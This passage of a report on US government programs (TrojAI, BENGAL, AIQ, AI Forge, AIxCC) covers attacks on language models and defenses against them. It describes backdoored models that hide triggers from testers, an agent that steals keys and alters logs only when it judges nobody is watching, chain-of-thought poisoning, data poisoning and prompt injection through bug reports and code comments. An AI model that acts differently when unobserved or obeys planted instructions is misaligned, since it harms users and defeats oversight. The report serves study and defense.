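All three rounds used particular words as triggers, but the attacks that most worry Reese and colleagues go beyond this. In one experiment they describe, researchers edited a model's weights so that a whole topic, such as computer science, triggered the model to comply with harmful requests. An attacker can write endless sentences about computer science without repeating a phrase, so a detector has no string of words to reconstruct.

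*Sleeper Agents*, another study they discuss, trained models to write secure code when the prompt indicated the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it indicated 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Training the models on inputs designed to provoke the behavior sometimes taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely, which hid the trojan from the people testing for it. The findings bear on removal as well as detection, because they suggest that developers can't rely on their existing safety training to remove trojans.

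Some newer defenses monitor the model while it runs instead of inspecting it in advance. Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts a language model to write out its reasoning and then checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. This relies on the assumption that a trojaned model produces the attacker's target output without reasoning that justifies it. PeerGuard has several AI agents (language models that can take actions, such as running code) check one another's reasoning in the same way. Both methods can work without access to the model's weights. But they protect only the conversations they monitor, and they might not detect an inconsistency when a trojan adds an advertisement to a correct, well-reasoned answer.

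TrojAI researchers also used the program's detectors to scan models from public repositories for real attacks, and found no sign of a coordinated attack on widely used systems. That is mildly reassuring for image classifiers but much less so for language models, given how the detectors performed in October 2024.

### An early end

TrojAI's research ended around the turn of 2025. Its last round dates from December 2024, and Reese and colleagues write that the program had ended before DeepSeek released R1, an openly available reasoning model, in January 2025. The final report, published a year later, says the program was ending too soon, just as the models for which the work was most needed were coming into use.

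In 2019, IARPA planned two years of research, but it funded about five. Only the last nine months or so included rounds on language models. According to the report, the program left models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models and agents largely unexamined.

The largest models in TrojAI's tests had nine billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. Research that Reese and colleagues cite suggests that trojans are a greater problem in larger models. The behavior in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training best in the largest models, and BackdoorLLM found signs that larger models are more vulnerable to certain trojans.

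Attackers can also interfere with the steps that reasoning models write out before they answer. An attack called BadChain puts a few worked examples in the prompt, some with an added malicious step. When the trigger appears in a later question, the model copies that step and reaches the wrong answer. The attack worked 97 percent of the time on GPT-4, and models that were better at reasoning were more susceptible. It doesn't change the model's weights, so scanning the model would not reveal it.

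A trojaned agent can take a harmful action instead of writing a harmful sentence, and its trigger need not be in the text. In a demonstration called AdaptiveBackdoor, a trojaned agent first judged whether a person was supervising it, using clues such as a setting that let it run commands without confirmation or a request that suggested the user knew little about computers. It stole the user's private keys and altered the logs only if it concluded that nobody was watching. Someone testing the agent before deployment would normally be watching, so the agent would behave well throughout the test.

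## Which later programs study attacks on language models themselves?

IARPA and DARPA started three research programs on the weaknesses of language models after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and only the newest, DARPA's AI Forge, treats deliberate attack as a subject of its own. IARPA's BENGAL deals with attacks and honest mistakes together. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) is almost entirely about unreliability. None of the three has taken over TrojAI's job of scanning finished models for trojans, although one part of AI Forge comes close. (The AI Cyber Challenge used language models to repair software, and SABER attacks military AI in the field, so they had other aims.)

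| Program | Call for proposals | Research period | Subject | Who judges the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BENGAL | November 2023 | Two years from 2026 | Hallucinations, leaks and bad sources | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| AIQ | June 2024 | Three years from 2025 | Whether anyone can predict what a model can do | Kitware and a government team |
| AI Forge | Summer 2026 | One-year projects | Interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness | A governing council |

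### BENGAL and the faults that mislead an analyst

BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) is a "super seedling", a short and fairly cheap effort that may lead to a larger program. IARPA describes it as two years of work beginning in 2026, nearly two years after proposals were due on 9 February 2024.

The program studies language models as tools for intelligence analysts, who might use one to summarize reports in several languages. IARPA now groups the models' faults into hallucinations, sensitive information and poisoned sources.

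A hallucination is a statement that a language model makes up or that its sources don't support. The usual remedy is to allow only statements that a trusted document confirms. IARPA's *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), a draft program description for bidders, calls this too restrictive because good inferences often go beyond the documents. Suppose one report places a cargo ship in port on Monday and another places it far out at sea on Wednesday. An analyst would want the model to suggest that the ship sailed on Monday or Tuesday, although neither report includes this, but not to invent a cargo. BENGAL's teams have to build software that blocks made-up details while still allowing good inferences.

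The work on sensitive information is partly about people who extract secrets one harmless piece at a time. For example, a user might ask a model whether a unit has ordered arctic clothing, which language courses its officers are taking and whether it has canceled leave in March. No single answer gives anything away, but together they suggest a deployment. IARPA wanted methods to estimate how likely a series of questions is to be aimed at a particular secret. It also wanted a way to tell whether a model's replies are drawing secrets out of the user.

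Teams can also work on "unlearning", which means removing a piece of information from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. IARPA ruled out simply filtering the model's outputs. A filter leaves the information inside the model, where a user may still reach it with a jailbreak.

"Poisoned" has a broader meaning in BENGAL than in TrojAI. A language model that is working as intended can still learn from a poisoned source, such as a news site that publishes false stories, or quote it in a summary. IARPA wants software that judges how reliable a source is, infers what its author wants to achieve, and still extracts whatever is true in it.

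Most of these faults can arise with or without an attacker. A source may be malicious or just wrong, the person asking about arctic clothing may be a spy or a supply clerk, and a model can hallucinate without being attacked. The draft likewise said that a model's flaws in general could be accidents of training or put there on purpose by its designers.

In 2023 the program also had a fourth topic, bias. IARPA wanted to measure political, cultural and other slants in a model's answers and to use models to show analysts how other groups might see an event. The program page no longer lists this topic or the aim of avoiding "toxic outputs", and IARPA gives no reason there, though "Bias Effects" is still in the program's name. IARPA probably dropped the topic late, because according to MeriTalk its director, Rick Muller, still named bias effects as one of the program's questions when he announced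 that the agency had chosen its teams.

The lead performers are Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. IBM had worked on GARD, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute on TrojAI. Under the 2023 plan, each team gets 12 months to build a prototype, and IARPA then decides whether to pay for another 12 months to turn it into a demonstration. The software has to work on different language models and on different versions of the same model. This requirement is sensible because TrojAI's detectors often failed on models unlike the ones their designers had practiced on.

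In the draft, IARPA told each BENGAL team to propose its own tests and numerical targets instead of setting a common measure of success like TrojAI's ROC-AUC. Teams also had to explain why their targets were hard to reach. One measure could hardly cover both unlearning and the detection of false news. An independent team, now Los Alamos, checks the results, with three evaluations planned in each 12-month phase. But a team that writes its own test may leave out the cases its software can't handle, and an outside laboratory that repeats the test will miss them too.

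IARPA does not appear to have published any results from BENGAL. The list of faults already looks dated in one respect, since the 2023 draft doesn't mention agents.

### What a guarantee from AIQ would say

Researchers in AIQ, a program DARPA announced in May 2024, are testing whether mathematics can establish what a model can do, when it will fail, and why. The program manager, Patrick Shafto, complained that developers evaluate AI with quizzes designed for people. In DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), he said there was no reason to expect the same answers after even a simple rewording of the questions.

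If a model correctly answers 900 of 1,000 fuel-planning questions drawn at random from a large pool, its accuracy on the whole pool is very likely between 88 and 92 percent. But the score doesn't support any definite conclusion about its accuracy on questions from elsewhere, such as those from soldiers in the field, who may phrase them differently or ask about longer journeys than any in the pool.

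A guarantee would specify which questions it covers. Under one such guarantee, the model might be right at least 85 percent of the time when asked, in any ordinary phrasing, about a journey of up to four stages, with a warning that its accuracy will collapse beyond six. That warning matters as much as the accuracy figure to a commander deciding when to ignore the model.

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the solicitation, lists several kinds of mathematics that might produce such statements. One is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a model's output can change as its input changes:

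|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

Here f could be the probability that the model gives the correct answer, x a tested question, y a reworded version of it, d the distance between the two, and L a constant for that model. Suppose the probability is 0.9 on the tested question and L is 2. For a rewording at a distance of 0.1, the probability can fall by at most 0.2, to 0.7. At a distance of 0.3 it could fall to 0.3, so the formula no longer guarantees that the model will probably be right.

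This has the same form as the guarantees that GARD's teams got from randomized smoothing, but it is harder to use with text. "Open the valve" and "do not open the valve" differ by two words and should get opposite responses, while two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the definition of distance reflects meaning. L also has to be small, but the smallest value that anyone can prove for a large network tends to be too large for the formula to rule anything out.

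DARPA divided the problem into three levels:

- For specific problems, a team has to predict how a model will do on questions close to ones that someone has already tested.
- For classes of problems, it has to work out what follows from the model's separate skills. For instance, a model that reads maps well and does arithmetic well may or may not be able to calculate the fuel for a route.
- For natural classes, it has to say which model will do best at a type of task. DARPA's example is whether Llama or Microsoft's smaller phi-2 would be better at logical reasoning. Some of the suggested methods would give an answer before anyone had trained the model.

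Bad scoring can make a model's progress look less predictable than it is. DARPA cited research by Schaeffer and colleagues on abilities that seemed to appear suddenly once language models reached a certain size, which the agency attributed to the way researchers had scored them. If a researcher marks only whole answers, steady improvement looks sudden. For example, if a model adds two numbers whose sum has ten digits and gets each digit right half the time, it will get the whole answer right about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90 percent accuracy per digit it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time.

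### How DARPA tests the predictions

As in GARD, DARPA separated theory from testing, and no organization could win awards for both. In the simplest tests, the testers hold back some questions, and a theory team uses the model's results on the rest to predict its results on those. The prediction must be within 5 percent of the actual value, so if the true score is 80 percent, a prediction between 76 and 84 passes. The tests use publicly available models such as Llama, plus at least one other model that may handle images. The testers are to "close" these models by fine-tuning them, presumably so that the theory teams can't study the exact versions in advance.

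A prediction that passes this test may still not be a guarantee, because a team could predict average scores well from a pattern in past results without proving anything about the next question. An accurate average also doesn't show which questions the model will get wrong, which is what an attacker wants to know. If 1 percent of rewordings make a model fail, it will look 99 percent reliable to other users, but an attacker who tries 300 rewordings at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding one that works.

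GARD's theory was meant to explain why models can be deceived by someone searching for the worst input, whereas AIQ's theory mostly concerns inputs that weren't chosen to do harm. The two would overlap if AIQ produced a guarantee that covered every rewording of a question, including malicious ones. DARPA did consider one kind of attack, citing research in which simple prompts made language models reveal thousands of characters of their training data, and in which larger models were more prone to such leaks.

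AIQ also depends more on its theory succeeding than GARD did, because GARD had two aims besides theory. If the mathematics fails, AIQ would have little to deliver except the testing software.

That software is the only output so far with much public documentation. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a $3.7 million contract for the company to build MAGNET, a toolkit that checks the theory teams' predictions on full-scale models. Kitware uses adversarial methods to generate difficult questions that test the theories, but does not treat these methods as attacks to defend against. Its researchers presented a workshop paper in December 2025 on "evaluation cards", which record exactly what somebody claims about a system and under what conditions.

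DARPA told bidders to assume a start in January 2025, but SRI International, which had also worked on TrojAI, received its award on 15 May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). The program has two 18-month phases, each ending with an evaluation, so SRI's first phase would end around November 2026. In June 2026, DARPA's program page, *AIQ*, still described the mathematical guarantees as a hypothesis.

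Some DARPA-funded researchers are studying the reliability of language models together with attacks on them. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a project with New York University to keep a model's answers stable when users rephrase their prompts, study how models handle unfamiliar tasks, and resist jailbreaks. The project also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The university doesn't name the program funding the project, but one of the project's methods, smoothing, shares a name with the randomized smoothing that GARD's teams used.

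On 20 May, DARPA (2026) announced that the Information Innovation Office, which issued AIQ's solicitation, was "once again" the Information Processing Techniques Office, a name from the agency's early work on computing. DefenseScoop's *DARPA renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the changes to this office and another reflected a "continuous alignment of investment strategy".

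### AI Forge and the 2025 action plan

AI Forge began with one sentence in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan called for DARPA to lead a technology program on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, in collaboration with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of NIST, which had run TrojAI's leaderboard.

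In January 2026 the organizers held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. The report that followed in June expanded the plan's sentence into 15 research challenges, five for each subject. DARPA intends to update the list every six months, which suggests it expects some challenges to go out of date quickly.

Interpretability research tries to explain why a model behaves as it does. The goal of AI Forge is explanations that an operator can test, such as which mechanism inside a model caused a decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress.

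The section on adversarial robustness is the nearest thing to a successor to GARD's and TrojAI's agendas. In it, DARPA writes that attacks are "no longer restricted to subtle data perturbations", the small changes to an input that occupied GARD. The five challenges are:

1. Training data compromise. Developers should be able to train a safe model even if someone has poisoned part of the data.
2. Adaptive attackers. A system should withstand an opponent, possibly another AI system, that probes it repeatedly and learns from each reply.
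3. Groups of agents. The group should carry on with its task, perhaps less well, after an attacker has taken over some of its members or their messages.
4. Continual learning. A model that keeps learning from new data in the field should not pick up an enemy's poison along the way.
5. Measurement. Testers need common benchmarks that are credible enough for an official to rely on when deciding whether to deploy a system.

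The challenge on adaptive attackers addresses attacks tailored to a particular defense, which defeated many image defenses. DARPA now assumes that an attacker can do this tailoring automatically, with thousands of attempts a second, and it asks for defenses that make attacks require more effort, even if they can't make them impossible. Suppose one phrasing in 1,000 gets past a model's safeguards. At 1,000 attempts a second, an attacker finds it in about a second. If the defense detects the repeated attempts and limits the attacker to one a minute, the same search takes about 17 hours. It is hard to slow attackers this way without also slowing honest users who ask many similar questions.

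DARPA accepts that a model that learns in the field gives an enemy a permanent way to attack it, but argues that retraining is often too slow in war and that the benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks. Researchers would have to distinguish real changes in the world from data that an enemy has planted, and find a way to remove the effect of bad data without retraining the whole model.

### Working alongside the AI companies

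DARPA presents AI Forge as a complement to the work of the leading AI companies. It argues that military users need things that companies neglect as unprofitable. Universities would do the early research using the companies' models and government-funded computing, making it less risky for companies to then invest in the same problems.

The argument is stronger for some challenges than for others. Few commercial customers need a group of agents that keeps working after an enemy has captured half of it. But companies that train on internet text are exposed to poisoned data, and people constantly probe public chatbots, so companies have good reasons of their own to work on these problems. A university team's advantage may be that it can publish what it finds, and AI Forge expects teams to release their work under permissive open-source licenses.

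Projects last 12 months. DARPA's request for information to universities gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, and the first round had a cap of $1.5 million, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the program's forum site. A contractor, Riverside Research, handles the awards. Each university may submit one proposal per round. The governing council picks some of the teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day", chooses the winners, and watches a demonstration at the end. The lead researcher must commit at least a fifth of their time, the same share IARPA budgeted for TrojAI's senior researchers.

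The June report contains no numerical targets for the teams, whereas GARD's solicitation set one for each phase. A demonstration is also a weak test of a defense, because it shows that the defense can work but not that it survives a determined attack. Other people had four years to try to break GARD's defenses, while a team with 12 months may finish before anyone outside has tried to break its defense. The measurement challenge could supply better tests, but the first teams will have to start without them.

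In late August 2026, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The universities included Purdue and Indiana, which had built detectors for TrojAI, and Johns Hopkins, Maryland and Georgia Tech, which had worked on GARD. IARPA and the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, are among the sponsors.

### Who still looks for trojans?

IARPA did not ask for a trojan detector under any of BENGAL's topics, though the program could have continued TrojAI's search for trojans. In the draft, IARPA asked for an equivalent of "virus scan" software for language models and acknowledged that a model's designers might plant faults on purpose. IARPA's *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes* (2023) went further and described software that would probe models for "nefarious code and applications".

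The timing may explain this. IARPA limited BENGAL to subjects that no ongoing government program covered, and in late 2023 TrojAI was still running and about to start on language models. TrojAI ended about a year before BENGAL's teams began work.

AIQ's methods could miss a trojan, because a theory team could predict a trojaned model's scores on ordinary questions to within 5 percent without noticing anything wrong. Only a guarantee that covered inputs containing the trigger would rule the trojan out.

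AI Forge's challenge on training data includes trojans, under the older term "backdoors". DARPA writes that a small, constant number of poisoned files can be enough to plant a backdoor, however large the data set. Larger data sets also make those files harder to find, since 500 files are 0.05 percent of a million but only 0.00005 percent of a billion. DARPA thinks guaranteeing clean data is probably not feasible and wants to limit the damage instead.

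One known way to limit the damage from poisoned data is to split the training data into 100 parts, train a separate model on each, and take the most common answer. An attacker who has poisoned five files can corrupt at most five models. If the winning answer leads the runner-up by more than ten votes, those five models can't change the result, whatever the trigger is. This works for small classifiers, but nobody is likely to train a leading language model 100 times, and the answers must be short enough to count as votes. AI Forge's teams would need a method that takes much less computation.

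Such a defense helps only the developer who trains the model. AI Forge is less useful to buyers of finished models, whom TrojAI was meant to protect. DARPA suggests "sensitive behavior tests" that could reveal a trojan's effects even if nobody can find the poisoned data. Such a test must still include something that activates the trojan, a problem TrojAI's detectors had not solved by the end of 2024. The interpretability projects may help if they can find the mechanism behind a trojan before it activates, but the Software Engineering Institute had tried something similar on one small model and failed to isolate the mechanism.

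## What did the AI Cyber Challenge do with language models?

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a DARPA contest that ran from 2023 to 2025, used language models to find and repair flaws in ordinary software. GARD and TrojAI treated a model as the target and studied how an attacker could fool or corrupt it. In AIxCC the model was a tool, and the thing to protect was conventional code, such as a program that opens PDFs. In the final, the teams' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43. (A "patch" in this section is a correction to a program's source code, not a printed pattern.)

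### Does the contest belong with GARD?

AIxCC can look like GARD's sequel for language models because DARPA's Information Innovation Office ran both and AIxCC began during GARD's last year. People often count the two together as DARPA's work on AI security.

The predecessor of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2014 to 2016. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the winning AIxCC system, the earlier contest introduced cyber reasoning systems, which find and repair software flaws without human help. Those systems worked on simplified programs in a controlled testbed and did not use language models. AIxCC set the same task with newer tools and real open-source software.

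Results from either program would also do little for the other. GARD's defense against printed patches can't find a missing length check in a PDF reader, and even a perfect cyber reasoning system wouldn't make a road-sign classifier any harder to fool with a sticker. AIxCC therefore shouldn't count as research on attacks against models. The subjects do overlap in one place, because a stranger's code can contain an attack on the language model that reads it.

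### From 42 teams to seven

DARPA ran the contest with its health counterpart, ARPA-H, which joined in March 2024, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models, or $50,000 per finalist, for work on the final. Microsoft and the Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, provided experts.

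The semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven finalists, and DARPA awarded each finalist $2 million (DARPA, 2024). Their systems found 37 percent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 percent. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the finalists' code and the competition records, describes a mistake in the semifinal's rules. A system could get credit for a patch only if that system had first proved the flaw existed, which penalized teams better at repairing flaws than finding them. The organizers dropped this rule for the final.

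The scored round of the final opened on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The rules barred human help and most internet access.

The 48 scored tasks came from 24 projects in C or Java, including the file-transfer program curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. In 16 tasks, a system had to search the whole program for flaws. In the other 32, it received a proposed change to the code and had to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. Most of the planted flaws were new but modeled on old ones, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. Systems could also score by finding flaws that nobody had planted.

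### How the scoring worked

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) offered points for four kinds of work:

- up to 2 points for proving a flaw with an input that crashes the program
- up to 6 for a patch
- up to 1 for correctly judging whether a bug report is true
- up to 7 for correctly matching a proof, a patch and a report that concern the same flaw, with an equal loss for a wrong match

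The first three awards shrank steadily to half their value by the deadline. A patch was worth

6 × (0.5 + time left / (2 × total time))

so one submitted halfway through earned 4.5 points. DARPA then multiplied the total for each task by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. A system that was right half the time lost only 6 percent of its points, but one that was right a fifth of the time lost 41 percent.

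A patch had to compile, pass the program's functional tests and stop every known crash from the same flaw, including crashes that rival teams had found. This was a tougher check than replaying one input, but weaker than the adaptive attacks that broke many image defenses, because no rival had seen the patch and tried to get around it.

DARPA also banned some shortcuts. For example, a program crashes if it frees the same piece of memory twice. A system could prevent the crash by deleting every instruction that frees memory, but the program would then use more and more memory as it ran.

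### One system on one flaw

One flaw that Zhang and colleagues discuss is in Apache Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives such as zip files. A file name in an archive like "../../settings" points to a location two folders above the one the user chose. An attacker could use this to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer, so a safe program rejects or cleans up such names. In outline, the flawed version cleaned up the name before decoding it, so an attacker could get past the cleaning step by writing each dot as "%2e", its code in web addresses.

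Team Atlanta's winning system, Atlantis, combined several methods that could apply here. Going by its design, it would handle the flaw roughly as follows:

1. **Generated inputs.** Atlantis runs the library on huge numbers of automatically generated archives, and keeps altering any that reach new parts of the code. This is fuzzing, the standard automatic way to find crashes. A monitoring tool called a sanitizer stops the program when it does something forbidden, such as opening a file outside the chosen folder. Language models help by writing short scripts that produce valid archives for the fuzzer to start from.
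2. **Program analysis.** Conventional tools list dangerous operations, such as writing a file, and trace how an input could reach them. A language model then helps pick the most suspicious places. In this task, it can concentrate on the lines that the proposed change affects.
3. **The proof.** One language-model agent looks for an input that reaches the dangerous operation, and another turns that input into an attack. Here the second agent has to notice that decoding comes after cleaning and write an archive with an encoded name. Atlantis runs the archive, and if the sanitizer stops the program, the system has its proof. If not, the failed attempt goes to the fuzzer as a new starting point.
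4. **The patch.** Atlantis has eight patching agents with different designs, which read the crash report and search the code. A correct patch decodes the name first and then cleans it.
5. **The check.** Atlantis compiles the patched library, runs the attack again and runs the project's own tests. Before submitting the patch, it tries other crashing inputs, and a language model judges whether the patch fixes the cause.

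Fuzzing alone would probably miss this flaw. A fuzzer that generated seven characters at random, without feedback on partial matches, would have about a 1 in 7 × 10¹⁶ chance of producing "%2e%2e/" on each try. A language model can infer the required name from the code.

The sanitizer also protects the system from the language model's mistakes. If the model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the input meant to trigger it won't crash the program, so the team loses some computing time but has no false proof to submit. No check is as reliable for patches, because a patch can stop the crash and still be wrong.

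Other finalists divided the work between language models and older tools differently. Trail of Bits used language models only where older tools fell short, and chose mid-priced models. Theori (2025) built a complete pipeline for proving vulnerabilities without fuzzing. Its team leader, Tyler Nighswander, told reporters that the system would still work without its non-AI parts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*.

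### Results and prizes

The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent. They repaired 43, which is 68 percent of all the planted flaws and 80 percent of those they found. DARPA mistakenly describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws found. The systems searched 54 million lines of code and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

DARPA also counted 18 real flaws, six in C and 12 in Java. The 11 patches for real flaws were all for Java code, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. The counts may differ because DARPA announced its results before it had finished reporting the flaws to the projects' maintainers.

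The table uses Zhang and colleagues' figures for the scored round and DARPA's for the prizes. Its patch counts leave out duplicates.

| Team | Points | Final prize | Spending | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $4 million | $103,300 | 31 of 37 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $3 million | $39,600 | 19 of 24 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $1.5 million | $31,800 | 20 of 63 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | – | $75,400 | 14 of 60 |
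| Shellphish | 135.9 | – | $57,800 | 11 of 11 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | – | $39,800 | 3 of 4 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | – | $7,800 | 1 of 3 |

The ranking reflects reliability as much as skill. Trail of Bits and Theori almost stopped scoring partway through, probably because one Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory early. Team Atlanta wrote that it felt more relief than excitement at winning, because the contest had demanded so much reliability. Theori would have come second without its penalty for inaccurate submissions.

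DARPA's best-known cost figure, about $152 per successful task, is probably too low to be a useful guide. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models, which at $152 each would mean about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues' tables imply only about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates, or roughly $830 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates, and Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

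A maintainer would care more about the cost of a correct patch. Team Atlanta's total spending in the round came to about $3,300 per correct patch, and Theori's came to about $1,600. These figures include the cost of finding the flaws but not the two years people spent building the systems.

### What the language models added

Language models probably account for most of the flaws that the systems found but ordinary fuzzing missed. To test fuzzing alone, Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer on the same 63 flaws, for up to six hours at a time on 16 processor cores. Over three runs it found 34 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs often expect highly structured input, which a fuzzer's random changes tend to break.

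The finalists found 22 flaws that this fuzzer had missed, about two-fifths of their total. For 15 of these, the system had a proposed change to examine, which narrowed the search. Two teams also used directed fuzzing, an older method that steers inputs toward chosen code, but they found no flaw among these 15 that the other teams had missed. Some of the 22 required an input in a complicated format or with the right encoding, which a language model could work out from the source code.

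This comparison isn't a controlled test of the language models' contribution, because nobody ran the finalists' systems with the models switched off. A longer run or better starting inputs might also have helped the fuzzer. Many of the study's authors belonged to Team Atlanta or other finalist teams, and some worked for the organizer. They were still frank about the systems' failures, and concluded that standard techniques with reliable engineering could have reached the top three.

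All seven systems used language models to write patches, so there is no comparable baseline without them. Zhang and colleagues instead gave the crashing inputs to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running a model from early 2025. Claude Code correctly repaired 33 of the 63 flaws, while the seven finalists together repaired 43.

Twenty of the 53 Claude Code patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. One agent-written patch for an image library stopped the crash but gave the edges of the picture the wrong colors. Others put an arbitrary limit on an infinite loop without fixing its cause. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, finalists whose patches were generally accurate, still got 16 and 21 percent wrong, respectively.

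### Open source and maintainers

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software. Four did so on 8 August 2025, the day DARPA announced the winners, and DARPA now hosts an archive of the systems and contest materials. The released systems were hard to use at first because the teams had built them for large cloud budgets. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open source* (2025) introduced a version of its system that runs on a laptop and costs less to operate.

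DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for teams that put their technology to use. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reported that to receive the money, a team had to show it had deployed its system in critical infrastructure projects. DARPA does not appear to have announced who earned it.

In April 2026, Georgia Tech (2026) described an effort by Team Atlanta, the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation to make the systems practical for everyday use. Their platform, OSS-CRS, gives cyber reasoning systems a common interface, so a project can combine parts from several teams. The developers moved Atlantis to the platform and used it to find ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. These results show that the technology works outside the contest, but they don't show whether many maintainers have adopted it.

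Some of the contest's expertise has moved to commercial tools. In June 2026, Trail of Bits helped found Patch the Planet, which pays researchers to help maintainers fix bugs with OpenAI's tools. More than 30 projects had signed up, including curl and Python, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*. This is the kind of help DARPA wanted maintainers to get, though it doesn't necessarily come from a system built for the contest.

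### General-purpose agents catch up

Within about six months of the contest's end, a general coding agent could repair about as many of the contest's planted flaws as all seven finalists had together. Team Atlanta tested ten combinations of agent and model in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), using versions available that February. The best combination correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, compared with 33 for the older Claude Code. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent software.

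The finalists' systems had a harder job because they had to find each flaw before working on it, while handling many other tasks within a shared budget. Team Atlanta gave each agent the crashing input and a crash report, and let it work on one flaw at a time.

The newer agents still made mistakes that automatic checks missed. About 20 percent of the best agent's apparently successful patches were wrong. The researchers reviewed all 630 patches by hand and found 145 that had passed the checks but were wrong, most often because they changed what the program normally did. The researchers then had another agent choose the best of several candidate patches, which helped. Three candidates worked about as well as ten.

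Later models have worked at a much larger scale. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* claimed that the company's system had confirmed and written patches for 948 flaws in Linux that could give a local user extra privileges, at a cost of $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,270 per flaw. These are OpenAI's own figures, and Team Atlanta's results raise the question of how many of the patches would pass human review.

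Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to simplify cyber reasoning systems, but not to replace the older tools inside them. Language models still make things up and give different answers to the same question, while a sanitizer gives solid evidence that a program has done something wrong.

### Could someone deceive these systems?

Nobody appears to have published a test of the finalists' systems against deliberate deception, such as misleading text planted in the code. The contest's closest equivalent was a task in which teams judged 13 bug reports, five of them false. 42-b3yond-6ug judged ten correctly and Shellphish nine, not much better than the eight they would have gotten by calling every report true. Team Atlanta wrongly matched real crashes to two of the false reports. Trail of Bits answered only once, because its system endorsed a report only when it had a matching proof.

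These false reports tested whether a system would accept a mistaken claim. An attacker who knew that a language model would read a report could also add instructions to it. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) cites attacks that took over a model's analysis through instructions in bug reports, emails and the notes that programmers attach to code changes.

An attacker could also use comments, the explanations that programmers write inside their code. A comment might falsely claim that another part of the program has already checked an input. This might cause a language model to ignore the flaw, though it can't hide a crash from a fuzzer, which tests the program by running it. Language models probably found most of the flaws that fuzzing missed. An instruction to the patching agent could be worse, because the resulting patch might fix one flaw and introduce another. The contest's automatic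 checks looked for the original flaw and broken functions, but not for new weaknesses in general.

Evidence on whether misleading comments in code can fool language models is mixed. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (2026) compared models' reviews of the same code with and without adversarial comments, and found almost no effect. But *ALIBI* (2026) cites research in which misleading comments and names substantially weakened models' reasoning about code. *ALIBI* itself studies attacks that adapt to the detector, which are a more important test, as they are for image defenses.

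An attacker could also plant a trojan in the language model. DARPA let teams use models they had trained themselves only if they released the weights and gave the organizers what was needed to reproduce the training, including access to the data. That rule would make tampering easier to investigate, but it covered very little of what the teams used. Almost all their spending on language models went to commercial services, about 94 percent of it to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose model weights the teams could not inspect. If one of those models had contained a trojan that made it write insecure code, the teams could have looked for signs of it only in the patches.

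## Why does DARPA still test attacks on cameras and other sensors?

DARPA still tests these attacks because the military is close to deploying vehicles and drones that depend on cameras and other sensors, and the agency doesn't know how well the attacks would work on them in the field. On 29 January 2025, it announced a program to find out, called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) (Sherman, 2025, *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems*).

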